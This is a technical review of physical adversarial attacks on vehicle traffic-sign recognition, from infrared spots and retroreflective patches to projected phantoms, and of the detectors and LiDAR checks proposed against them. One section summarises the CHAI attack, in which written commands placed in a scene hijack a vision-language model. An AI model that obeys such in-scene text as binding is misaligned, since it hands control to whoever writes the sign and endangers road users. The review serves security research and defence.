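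The laser attack by Sato and colleagues also could not control which wrong answer the system gave. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, removed that limit by replacing the laser with an infrared lamp behind a printed transparent film. The film casts a pattern of small squares, which gives the attacker many more options to search through than a single round spot does. They report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including tests with a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Like Sato and colleagues, they assume a camera without an infrared filter. They told Tesla, Mobileye, Mercedes and two sensor makers about the findings.

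Both teams built detectors. Sato and colleagues' detector looks for speckle, the fine grain of bright and dark dots that laser light produces on a rough surface. It first picks out the parts of the sign that have the false colours of infrared light, then raises an alarm if the grain in those parts covers more than 1% of the sign. They tested it on 75 attacked and 75 normal images from daytime and the same number from night-time. By day it caught 96% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the normal images. At night it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 6.7%.

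These samples are small, and 2.7% of 75 is only two images. The researchers also took the colour ranges from the same camera they used in the attack. Even if the daytime rate were the same on the road, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks, because false signs are rare. The check also relies on laser speckle, which an ordinary lamp like the one Zimmer and colleagues used does not produce, so it would probably miss much of their attack. Zimmer and colleagues designed their own detector, which divides the image of the sign into regions and looks for the projected pattern. They report an F1 score of up to 99%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

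An infrared filter would make both attacks useless, but it would also weaken the camera's vision at night. A carmaker might reasonably decide that missing an unlit pedestrian is a bigger danger than an attack with infrared lamps.

### Patches that light up under headlights

Unlike the light attacks described so far, a retroreflective patch needs no other equipment near the sign, because the victim's own headlights activate it. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) used patches that match the colour of the part of the sign they cover. The patches blend in by day, but at night they reflect the headlight beam back towards the car, and the camera records a bright block. One material that looked dark reddish-brown in the daytime images looked almost pure white under headlights.

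Their search aimed to lower the network's confidence in the true sign at night while keeping it high by day, so that the sign would still work normally in daylight. In a survey with 37 valid responses, participants rated the patched signs almost as natural as genuine ones. On a scale from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural), genuine stop signs averaged 1.81 and the two patched versions 1.94 and 2.04, while two older sticker attacks averaged 3.69 and 4.19.

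For the driving tests, the researchers put a camera on a car's dashboard and approached a stop sign and a 65 mph sign from 50 metres. Beyond 35 metres, the networks misread or missed the sign in at least 93.4% of frames at 5 km/h and at least 87.2% at 25 km/h. The attack on the speed-limit sign succeeded in more than 95% of frames at every distance. The attack on the stop sign weakened as the car came closer, succeeding in 28% to 78% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, depending on the speed and the network.

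The damage the stop-sign patch could do therefore depends on the car's speed. A car at 50 km/h has to start braking while the attack is still close to its strongest. A car at 30 km/h needs only 12 metres to stop, and by the time it is that close to the sign, the camera would have captured several frames in which the sign was readable. A driving system that retained those frames could still stop in time.

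The attack can also weaken when the camera is higher above the headlight, because the retroreflective patch sends light back to its source. In one test at 15 metres, raising the camera 50 centimetres above the headlight cut the attack's success rate against a stop-sign classifier to zero, though a detector still failed every time. That separation is an angle of 1.9 degrees at 15 metres but only 0.7 degrees at 40 metres, which may partly explain why the attack worked better from further away.

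The attacks worked even in weak daylight. The stop-sign attack reached a 100% success rate about ten minutes before sunset, and the speed-limit attack stayed above 90% at up to 4,000 lux, a range that would include many overcast afternoons. The patches also fooled the sign-recognition systems of two production cars, though less often than they fooled the research networks.

As a defence, Tsuruoka and colleagues propose a pair of polarising filters, each of which lets through only light vibrating in one direction. One filter goes on the headlight and the other, turned by 90 degrees, on the camera. According to the researchers, retroreflected light keeps its direction of vibration, so the camera's filter blocks it. Light scattered by an ordinary surface no longer vibrates in a single direction, so part of it passes through the filter.

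The tests used a stationary camera 15 metres from the sign. The filters reduced the attack's success rate on the stop sign from 100% to zero. On the speed-limit sign, the rate fell to zero for the detector but only to 25% for the classifier. The networks still recognised every genuine sign. A single filter on the camera did not reduce the attack's success on the speed-limit sign.

The problem with this explanation is that official signs also have retroreflective sheeting, so crossed filters that darken a retroreflective patch should also darken the sign around it. Enough light from the sign evidently came through at 15 metres. But even for light that the sign scatters, two ideal filters leave only about a quarter of the original brightness, and the researchers did not try the filters beyond 35 metres, where the attack is strongest and the sign is already dim. They acknowledge that they also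 did not test a patch designed by an attacker who knows about the filters.

### Why masking a sign does not work

Each of these defences checks for one kind of alteration, so a car would need several. If four independent defences each wrongly flagged 3% of genuine signs, together they would flag about 11%. A single defence against every small alteration would be much better, and PatchCleanser, a method developed for ordinary photographs, seems to be one.

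PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank mask and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with the mask in every position, and also with pairs of masks. If an attacker has altered only a small area, at least one mask hides the alteration completely. When all the masked images get the same label, the method certifies that label, which is meant as a mathematical guarantee that no patch up to a stated size could have changed it.

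The guarantee depends on the classifier still recognising the object when part of it is masked. It usually can with a dog, even if an ear is hidden. On a speed-limit sign, the mask can cover the digit that distinguishes it from other limits, and the classifier may then read the same wrong speed from many masked versions.

Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on simulated infrared attacks. It certified a wrong label for 54% of the attacked images and 13% of the unaltered ones. The mask in this test was slightly smaller than the infrared spot, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. However, this cannot explain the errors on unaltered signs, and a mask big enough to cover the spot did not solve the problem. PatchCleanser did even worse against Tsuruoka and colleagues' reflective patches. It stopped none of the attacks and reduced the recognition of unaltered stop signs from 100% to zero.

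A wrong certificate may be more harmful than none, because it would give the planning software grounds to rely on a wrong result. This failure is specific to signs and other objects whose meaning depends on a small area, so certified defences may still be useful elsewhere.

### Pictures that only a network takes for signs

Attackers can use the same kind of search to make pictures that a network reads as a sign and a person does not. Older pictures of this kind looked like coloured noise. In November 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues presented DiffSign, which makes such pictures with a text-to-image model, a program that draws a picture from a written description (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*).

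Such a model starts from random noise and turns it into an image step by step. DiffSign adjusts the starting noise, and part of the model's text input, until a sign detector classifies the image as the chosen sign with high confidence. A second term in the objective keeps the image close to a description such as "with a ghost on it", which prevents the word "STOP" from reappearing. The result might be a red shape with a cartoon on it that could pass for graffiti or an advertisement.

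The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. On average, the network detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames, but the rate differed greatly between the two signs. The false 5 km/h limit worked in about 97% to 99% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

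The pictures also worked well on other networks. The researchers computed the stop-sign pictures using one detector, and six others recognised them as stop signs in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for three versions of earlier attacks. It detected the new pictures from much further away, which left it enough time to react.

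An experiment with the descriptions suggests that this works because people rely mostly on the word, while the detector relies more on the red colour and octagonal shape. With the text removed from the stop sign, only 19% of people still recognised the picture as a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of cases. Removing the shape or the colour reduced the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. The disguise is still far from perfect. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

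Ma and colleagues also tried several defences. Blurring or compressing the camera image enough to help somewhat also harmed ordinary recognition. This trade-off was clearer with three programs that look for suspicious patches. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the network found only 4% of the genuine signs when it was used. With NAPGuard, the network still found 97% of the genuine signs, but the attack's success rate was 83%.

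The ContraNet method did better by comparing the label with the meaning of the picture. It caught the pictures without text but missed some that contained text, even when people could not read it. One suggested defence is to train detectors to give more weight to the words on a sign, so that the network accepts only pictures that resemble a real stop sign. This would prevent an attacker from disguising the picture, but the attacker could still print an undisguised picture of a stop sign.

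### Written commands

Newer driving systems may include a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Such a model can read any text in view, so a false sign aimed at it need not resemble an official one. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would follow written commands, such as "turn left", placed in its view.

The attack, whose name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", searches for wording, much as the earlier attacks search for a pattern. A second language model proposes commands, and the search keeps those that most often produce the action the attacker wants. The search also varies the sign's appearance. The researchers used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, an openly available model.

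The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a research system in which the model answers a series of questions about a driving scene before it chooses an action. In this test, the command existed only in the images. The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robotic car. These results show that a model can treat text in a scene as an instruction. They do not show how a production system would behave, since it might use the language model only for advice or check the planned path with separate software.

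Unlike in a sticker attack, the model reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as binding. Ignoring all text that is not on an official sign would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a language model, which can use messages that conventional sign recognition cannot, such as a handwritten "road flooded, turn back". A safer rule would let such text make the car more cautious but never less cautious. A false command could then still stop the car, but it could not make the car drive through a crossing with people on it.

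Distance measurements are even less useful against written notices than against stickers. An official stop sign has a standard size and mounting height, but a written notice can be any size and hang anywhere, so a LiDAR would correctly detect a board with nothing unusual about it.

### What LiDAR would record

Range measurements can't expose an altered sign, because the plate is physically there. If a vehicle accepts only signs that LiDAR confirms, the altered sign will pass that check. DiffSign posters are a partial exception, since they are subject to the same distance tests as any other picture of a sign.

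The intensity of LiDAR returns depends on the surface, so it might reveal more than depth does. But attacks that use light, such as a shadow, a flickering LED or a steady infrared spot, should leave the returns almost unchanged, because a LiDAR uses its own light and its receiver normally filters out other wavelengths.

In principle this is an advantage, since the intensity data would still show the genuine sign underneath, but the sign would be hard to read. The letters on a stop sign 0.75 metres wide are about 25 centimetres high. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, only four or five scan lines cross them at 32 metres, where a car at 50 km/h has to brake. That is fewer than the seven rows a simple dot-matrix display uses for a capital letter. Combining several sweeps would add detail, but the red and white parts of the sign may also look alike to an infrared laser, which would make the letters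 invisible to it.

Ordinary stickers should be easier to detect. They cover the retroreflective sheeting, so they should show up as dark areas on a bright plate. If a sticker covers an eighth of the square around the stop sign, the same LiDAR would get about 58 returns from it at 20 metres, 9 at 50 metres and 2 at 100 metres. Nine returns could be enough to notice something. Mud, snow and harmless graffiti would also cause dark areas, so this check would have its own false alarms.

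The laser reflection from retroreflective patches is harder to predict. Both the patch and the sign send laser light back, and the difference between them depends on the grade of each material and on how its coloured film affects infrared light. An attacker could try to match the sign's sheeting, but the patch must also stand out under headlights, and it is not clear that one patch can do both.

A paper poster should differ most clearly from an official sign, because it would look dim all over where the official sign looks bright. Intensity could therefore be useful against DiffSign pictures, unless they are printed on reflective sheeting. It would not help with written commands, because a genuine handwritten warning is as dim as a false one.

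All of this is inferred from how the materials reflect light. Sato et al., Tsuruoka et al. and Ma et al. measured their attacks with cameras and report no LiDAR intensity data, so their experiments do not show whether the differences would be large enough to use on the road.

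## Experiments with projected and displayed signs

Unlike an altered sign, a phantom sign has no plate behind it, so measuring distance should expose it easily. Most of the evidence on how commercial products react to phantoms comes from a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed phantoms to a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X. They also proposed GhostBusters, a detector that looks for phantoms using camera images alone. Neither product had LiDAR, so the tests are evidence about cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and any conclusion about LiDAR is an inference.

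### Speed limits projected for a Mobileye unit

The Mobileye 630 PRO, the unit from the earlier size experiment, warns the driver but does not control the car. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) put a projector 2.5 metres from a white screen, drove a Renault Captur fitted with the unit towards the screen, and changed one property of the projected sign at a time.

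The unit accepted the sign in every colour scheme tested, including black and white, but ignored all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a hexagon and a star.

The researchers also projected 21 speeds that real signs do not normally show. The unit ignored 15 of them and correctly displayed one, a 5. It displayed the other five as more familiar limits: 69 became 60, 71 became 70, 88 became 80, and both 180 and 190 became 110. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of signs would behave like this. Checking the displayed number against the legal speed limits would not help much, because the unit had already replaced the unusual number with a legal one.

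The sign had to be visible for only 100 milliseconds. The researchers made 20 drives for each hour of the day and found that the attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. However, a white screen close to the projector favours the attack. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for GhostBusters, notes that a projection has to be brighter if the car is further away. It puts daylight at 1,000 to 2,000 lux, far below the 7,000 lux that another team measured on a cloudy day. Projecting onto an ordinary wall by day is therefore probably harder than the patent application suggests.

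In the final test, a projector carried by a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a city street with a limit of 30, and the unit displayed 90. According to a 2019 Ars Technica article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019), Mobileye maintained that the same level of image recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous cars, because other inputs such as GPS would limit the effect of false visual data. A map that gives the limit as 30 would contradict the projection. A distance measurement would too, because it would show no gap between the sign and the wall.

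### Stop signs that last half a second

A phantom can be so brief that a driver is unlikely to notice it. The group's later article, *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), describes how they measured the shortest time a stop sign had to be visible for a Tesla Model X to detect it. They put a white screen 2 metres in front of the car and projected 24 videos onto it at 24 frames a second. In the first video, the stop sign appeared for one frame in every second, or about 41 milliseconds. In the next, it appeared for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. They also varied when the sign appeared within each second.

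The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which is ten frames. Videos with longer-lasting signs contained fewer of them, from 24 in the one-frame video to one in the last. If the team played each video once, the result at eleven frames is based on 14 signs, and the results for all durations above 416 milliseconds are based on 105 signs in total. That is enough to show that the car detected half-second signs reliably, but not to determine the threshold precisely. A screen 2 metres away is also an easy target, and a car approaching from further away might need more time.

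A second experiment used a moving car. The researchers put a 42-inch television on a closed campus road to simulate a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement that they had edited to show a stop sign in the upper left corner for 500 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. The researchers drove towards the television with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. The car identified the stop sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

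The group's accounts of that duration differ. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives it as 125 milliseconds. But *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* (Moiseev, 2021), a report for the security company Kaspersky on the team's conference talk, says that Mobileye needed about 125 milliseconds and Tesla about 400. The figure on the project page may reflect a confusion of the two products. The 500-millisecond figure fits the Tesla measurements better.

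The stop sign in the advertisement would have failed two of the distance tests. A 42-inch widescreen television is about 93 centimetres wide and 52 high, so a sign in one corner must have been much smaller than a genuine stop sign 75 centimetres wide. There was also no gap between the sign and the rest of the screen. The Tesla could have measured the sign's size with its cameras alone as it approached, but it either did not do so or obeyed the sign despite the result.

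A car could also catch such a brief phantom without measuring distance. At 50 km/h, a car takes more than three seconds to reach a real stop sign 50 metres ahead, so a sign that vanishes after half a second is suspicious. But trucks and trees also hide real signs, and a car that ignored every sign once it disappeared from view would drive through some real stop signs. The attacker can also leave the phantom on for longer, although people would then be more likely to notice it.

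### A projected pedestrian and a car with radar

In its most informative experiment on depth sensing, the group projected a picture of a pedestrian, not a sign, onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and automatically braked to 14 mph.

This Tesla had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. A picture on the road surface has no height, so neither the radar nor the ultrasonic sensors could have detected a person there. The car braked anyway, so the camera evidence was enough to make it act. The other sensors may still have influenced how hard it braked. The software might brake gently for an object that only the camera detects and harder when the radar confirms it, which would also explain the modest drop in speed. The article describes only one drive, which is not enough to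 show whether the other sensors had an influence.

On the project page, Nassi and colleagues suggest that the cause is probably a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car treats an object its camera detects as real even if no other sensor detects it. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the other sensors can miss pedestrians. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, and people reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do. If a radar missed one pedestrian in ten, a car that braked only when both the radar and the camera detected someone would fail to brake for one in ten of the people its camera had detected. That is much more dangerous than braking for an occasional phantom.

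The same reasoning applies to stop signs, since driving through a real one can kill someone, while stopping for a false one usually does not. But when a sign raises the speed limit, trusting the camera is the riskier choice, so caution cannot explain why a car would accept a projected 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street.

The stop-sign results may have a simpler explanation. The designers had a reason to combine camera and radar data for pedestrians, because both sensors can detect an obstacle, but radar cannot read a sign and may struggle to separate the plate from its post or a nearby guardrail. The software may therefore never have compared the stop sign with the radar data. In that case, the camera was the Tesla's only source of information about the sign in the advertisement, and the software did not choose it over the other sensors. In Teslas built without radar, the camera is also the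 only source of information about pedestrians.

The case for trusting the camera is weaker if the car has a LiDAR. The LiDAR assumed earlier would get about 700 returns from an adult 20 metres away and about 60 from a stop sign at 50 metres. If it has a clear view and all its returns come from the road or a wall further back, that is strong evidence that the object is not there, and a designer could reasonably let the LiDAR overrule the camera. Missing returns are much weaker evidence in heavy rain or at 200 metres, where a stop sign would give only about four returns, so trusting the camera makes sense again in those conditions.

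A car can carry LiDAR without using it to reject signs that produce no LiDAR returns. Qualcomm's sign reader, for example, has no such rule. Nassi and colleagues write that vehicles with radar and LiDAR also rely on the camera to avoid fatal mistakes, but the car in their experiment had no LiDAR. Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more careful in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of 121 papers. They represent each attack as a chain of errors from the sensor to the car's movement, and note the condition each step needs. One possible condition is that the camera dominates sensor fusion; if it does not, the false object never reaches the planning software.

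An attacker facing such a veto would have to deceive both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes combining camera attacks with false LiDAR points, which requires much more than a projector.

### How GhostBusters works

GhostBusters checks each sign that an ordinary sign detector finds. Its designers compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and identified seven properties that might distinguish the two: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. They built networks for the last four. They did not build one for size, which can be measured by stereo only with a second camera facing the same way, according to the patent application.

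When the detector reports a sign, the software makes four small images from the video, each for a different network:

- The context image shows the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out. The software cuts out an area around the sign equal to a ninth of the frame, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks a square of 45 by 45 pixels in the middle. The network judges whether a sign belongs there, for instance on a post and not in the sky.
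- The surface image is a close crop of the sign in full colour. The network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light image is the same crop, but each pixel keeps only the highest of its red, green and blue values. A projected sign often has a different brightness from a painted one lit by headlights.
- The depth image shows apparent motion. The software estimates how far, and in which direction, each part of the scene has moved between two consecutive frames, and turns the result into colours. This is a rough form of image-based depth.

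Each network produces its own verdict of "real" or "phantom", and a fifth network makes the final decision. This network combines the numbers from the layer just before each verdict rather than counting the verdicts, because those numbers contain more detail. GhostBusters then passes a warning to the car's control software, which decides how to respond.

The whole system has about a million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as VGG19, a well-known image network. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so its computing requirements would probably not prevent a carmaker from using it.

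To train the system, the researchers recorded genuine signs with a dashboard camera while driving through a city at night. They then drove past projections of 40 types of sign on nine surfaces. An existing sign detector found and cropped the signs in both sets, which together provided 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The researchers used a further 20,658 road images to train the context network on where signs do and do not belong. They trained the four networks separately and then trained the fifth on their output.

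### What the 99.4% figure means

The main result is a true-positive rate of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of zero. "Positive" here means "phantom", so GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms in the test without flagging any genuine sign. The patent application gives the same measure for each network and for combinations of them:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught with no genuine sign flagged |
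|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and depth | 72.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

The figure for the light network alone is garbled in the document and could be 1.7% or 17%. The researchers also trained a single ordinary network for comparison. It detected 90.6% of the phantoms according to the patent application, but 97.6% according to the 2023 article, so using several networks improved detection by between 2 and 9 percentage points.

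The depth network's 15% is low, but not surprising. A projected sign can be detected because it doesn't move against its background, but even a genuine sign hardly moves against its background between two consecutive frames. In the earlier example, the sign is 50 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 5 metres in front of a wall. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves 46 centimetres between frames, and the sign shifts against the wall by about a seventh of a pixel. At 20 metres, it shifts by about 2 pixels. Comparing frames half a second apart should reveal far more movement, so the weak result is evidence against this method, not against camera-based depth in general.

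Motion still helped when combined with other cues. Surface and depth together caught 99.0%, compared with 79.6% for surface alone. The context network raised the final system's rate by only 0.1 percentage points, from 99.3%, and that gain could come from just a few images. Nassi and colleagues argue that each network contributes something of its own, and they report that at least one network disagreed with the others on 90% of the images. But disagreement does not show that a network is useful.

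The table also shows how unstable this measure is. Surface alone caught 79.6% of the phantoms, but surface and light together caught none. A false-positive rate of zero requires an alarm threshold above the score of the most suspicious genuine sign in the test. If one genuine sign scores extremely high, the threshold rises above the scores of most or all of the phantoms too. A single unusual image can therefore make a combination that otherwise works well score badly, and a system that did well may not have been tested on such an image.

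GhostBusters raised no false alarms on the test set because the researchers set the threshold so that it would flag none of the genuine signs. On other roads, some genuine signs would presumably score above the threshold and trigger an alarm. The researchers had good reason to require a very low false-alarm rate, but the test set is too small to show that GhostBusters achieves one.

Even if all 5,108 test images had shown genuine signs and the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance, a test with no false alarms would only have shown with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 1,700. It would take about 300,000 genuine signs without a false alarm to demonstrate the rate of 1 in 100,000 required in the earlier base-rate example. The test images are also video frames, and neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so they provide less information than the same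 number of independent images would. The researchers did include some projections on surfaces that were not in the training data, which makes the test more convincing for new surfaces.

### Protection against attacks, including attacks on the detector

The researchers also measured how GhostBusters would change the success rate of phantom attacks on seven sign detectors. The phantoms fooled the detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases without GhostBusters, which cut the average success rate from around 90% to less than 1%. The 2023 article's introduction gives the remaining rate as 0.01%, which is hard to reconcile with a system that misses 0.6% of phantoms at its strictest setting. The 0.01% figure may refer to a lower alarm threshold, but "less than 1%" is safer to use.

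An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could try to design a phantom that fools it. The team tested the system against eight published methods for computing misleading images, all of which use full knowledge of the network under attack. Under these attacks, the combined system's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than that of any of its four networks alone.

The researchers also give physical reasons why such an attack is difficult. The attacker controls the projector but not the surface it projects onto. Bricks and leaves distort the picture, sunlight overpowers it, and headlights can wash out its details. A smooth surface avoids the distortion but is seldom where a sign would normally stand.

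These arguments are reasonable for a projector aimed at whatever surface is available, but an attacker can bring a surface. If he puts a smooth white board on a post at the roadside and projects a sign onto it, the surface and context look right, and the board moves against the background as a genuine sign does. Only the light would distinguish it from a genuine sign. A distance sensor would not help if the board was the right size and height. But the attacker would have to leave equipment at the roadside, losing the main advantage of a phantom, which is that it leaves no trace.

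### False signs outside the training data

The published results do not show how well GhostBusters would detect the on-screen advertisement that the group used to stop the Tesla. GhostBusters was trained on phantoms projected at night, whereas a screen is smooth, produces its own light and has no bricks or leaves showing through the picture. The context network might flag a stop sign surrounded by an advertisement, but by itself it detected only 4.9% of projected phantoms.

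Printed pictures are even further from the training data. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide a sign in an advertisement before it is printed, without ever visiting the road. They say the attacker could use a false stop sign to cause a collision, a false speed limit to slow traffic, or a false no-entry sign to divert it. Ink on paper reflects headlights instead of adding light, so the light network would have to detect a different kind of irregularity from the one it learned.

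A well-made counterfeit sign would probably pass all four checks, because it is a painted plate on a post in a normal place. GhostBusters was not designed to detect such signs, and the distance tests cannot detect them either.

In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) aimed a cheap projector at the camera, so that the false object formed inside the lens rather than on a surface. They tested three cameras, indoors and outdoors, and report success rates of up to 100%, depending on the distance between the projector and the camera. These tests attacked image classifiers, not a complete driving system.

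Motion could reveal a false sign formed by reflections inside the camera lens, even though there is no surface texture, such as bricks or leaves, to notice. As the car approaches, a genuine sign moves outwards in the picture according to its position in the scene, while a reflection moves according to the angle of the incoming light. A LiDAR would find no plate where the false sign appears and would measure whatever lies behind it, perhaps trees or open road.

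Projected lane markings are harder to detect with depth sensing. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack in which a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track for eight seconds. Real lane lines are painted on the road with no measurable thickness, so distance measurements cannot distinguish them from projected ones.

Other researchers have since proposed their own phantom detectors, including PhaDe, in an information security journal, and DeGhost, at a European security conference. The publisher's record of *Phantom of the ADAS* lists both 2024 papers among those that cite it. A fair comparison with GhostBusters would have to include screens and printed pictures as well as projections, and far more genuine signs than the 2020 test did. A high detection rate on projected signs alone would not show whether a detector also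 catches screens and prints, or how often it rejects genuine signs.

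## What LiDAR adds on recorded drives

The commercial products in the phantom experiments had no LiDAR, so those tests cannot show what LiDAR would have added. Recorded drives provide some evidence. Lazar and colleagues tested Qualcomm's sign-reading system, which combines camera images with LiDAR depth and intensity, on more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries. But the team built the system for ordinary traffic, and nobody attacked the signs or sensors on these drives. The results therefore show how well the system finds genuine signs, and only its design suggests how it would handle a false one.

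### Why Qualcomm gave up detecting signs in three dimensions

The team's first detector combined images with LiDAR points and output a three-dimensional box around each object, with a position, size and orientation. The team merged ten LiDAR sweeps to get more returns from distant objects. The detector located vehicles and pedestrians accurately but did poorly on signs.

Part of the problem was that distant signs produced few LiDAR returns. A handful can be enough to measure a sign's distance, but not to find its edges or the direction it faces, which the detector needed to draw a box.

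Small errors in calibration and timing also caused problems. Timing matters most when the car is turning. If the car turns at 15 degrees per second and the LiDAR data is 20 milliseconds older than the image, the two are misaligned by 0.3 degrees. At 100 metres, that is enough to move a point from the centre of a stop sign past the sign's edge in the image. Most of the points from another car at that distance would still land on that car.

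The replacement combines the camera image with the depth and intensity maps described earlier. It merges several LiDAR sweeps into these maps, using the car's recorded movement to calculate where the points would appear from the camera's current position. A median filter removes stray values from the depth map. In the intensity map, each pixel takes the highest value nearby, so that a single strong reflection from a sign is not averaged away by the dim background.

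An ordinary network layer takes its input from a fixed grid of neighbouring pixels, so it would combine the sign's image with whatever LiDAR data was at the same spot. Qualcomm's network uses the depth and intensity maps to shift its sampling points. If the bright plate in the LiDAR data lies slightly to the left of the sign's image, the network can still match the two. It also gives more weight to LiDAR data that forms a flat surface and has the brightness typical of signs, so metal barriers are less likely to interfere.

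This tolerance for misalignment might help an attacker. A network that can match a sign's camera image with a bright plate slightly to one side in the LiDAR data might also match a projected sign with a genuine sign next to it. A system that required strict alignment would be less likely to make that mistake, but it would miss genuine signs whenever the sensors drifted out of alignment.

Adding sweeps together also blurs moving objects, which might help the defender. The method assumes that objects are stationary, so if a truck carrying a picture of a sign drives at 20 metres per second, one second of sweeps spreads its points over 20 metres of road. The picture should then look quite unlike a sign on a post in the depth map. The stop sign on a moving school bus would be blurred in the same way, but other drivers have to obey that sign only when the bus has stopped.

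### How much the detector relies on LiDAR

The system missed 0.49% of annotated signs overall. It missed 0.32% in cities and 1.16% on highways, where cars pass signs faster and the camera gets fewer frames of each. It missed 0.67% by day and 0.17% at night. Lazar and colleagues attribute the low night-time rate partly to reflective signs standing out in headlights. They warn that the people who checked the data could have overlooked distant signs in the dark, so the true night-time rate may be higher.

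The complete system did worse when the team tested its tracker on deliberately difficult drives. Its recall was 0.74 and its precision 0.71, meaning that it missed 26% of what it should have found and that 29% of its detections matched no annotated sign. The team does not explain why it missed so much more here than in the headline result, a miss rate of 0.49%. One possible reason is that the headline figure counts a sign as found if the system detects it at some point on the approach, whereas recall counts individual frames. The tracker test also required a detected box to overlap the annotated one closely, so some of the errors were probably badly placed boxes around real signs.

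Precision is the more relevant measure for false signs, because accepting one is a false detection. The paper does not report what the system mistook for signs. Qualcomm's data contains 142 million annotated objects, so it presumably includes some pictures of signs on advertisements and vehicles. Counting how often the system accepted these as real signs would be informative and would not require staging attacks.

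The paper compares its combined camera and LiDAR network with the same network trained without LiDAR. Average precision was 0.65 with LiDAR and 0.62 without it. The gain was largest for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, from 0.46 to 0.51, and smallest for those larger than 96 by 96, from 0.89 to 0.90. LiDAR therefore mainly helps detect distant signs and adds little to the camera for the rest.

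This does not show what the combined network would do if the image showed a sign and the LiDAR data showed a bare wall. The camera-only network never had LiDAR data, so it could not have learned to depend on it. A more direct test would be to delete the plates' LiDAR returns from recordings of genuine signs and see whether the combined network still reported the signs.

Another result suggests that the network relies heavily on appearance, which is also what an attacker can copy most easily. Lazar and colleagues argue that LiDAR should help a detector work in new countries, because signs are flat plates at standard heights everywhere. They trained their network on the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of drives in 14 European countries, where it scored 0.55. It scored only 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide data, although both collections used the same sensor set-up. Training on Qualcomm's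 data raised the score to 0.65. Differences in how people labelled the signs may explain part of the drop from 0.55 to 0.38, but a network that relied mainly on geometry should have lost less.

The paper mentions adversarial attacks as one of the conditions that degrade cameras, but it does not test any.

### Rules for panels and the backs of signs

Qualcomm's system labels each sign it detects, and two of the labels use LiDAR in ways that could affect how it handles false signs. The "embedded" label marks a sign that lies within a larger panel and matches the panel's position and orientation. Because matching position includes matching distance, the label excludes a small sign that stands in front of a panel and only appears to be inside it.

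The rule compares detected signs with each other, so it applies to a stop sign printed on a billboard only if the detector has also identified the billboard as a sign. Otherwise, the system treats the printed stop sign as a separate sign. Once a sign meets the conditions in a single frame, it keeps its "embedded" label for as long as the system tracks it. This prevents the label from flickering, but one bad frame can mislabel a sign for that whole time.

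The label for the backs of signs may be more useful against false signs, although the team did not design it for that purpose. A classifier labels each sign as readable, unreadable or seen from behind. Using camera images, it sometimes labels the back of a sign as a front. Only the front has retroreflective sheeting, so the back gives much weaker LiDAR returns. If a sign is labelled as a front but its LiDAR intensity is below a threshold, the system changes the label to "back of sign", and a later stage discards the sign as irrelevant to the driver.

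A speed limit projected on a plain wall, and probably one on a paper poster, would also look like the front of a sign to the camera but have weak LiDAR returns. If the system applied the rule literally, it would treat both as the backs of signs and ignore them. This rule is the closest the design comes to rejecting false signs, although the detector itself does not require LiDAR support.

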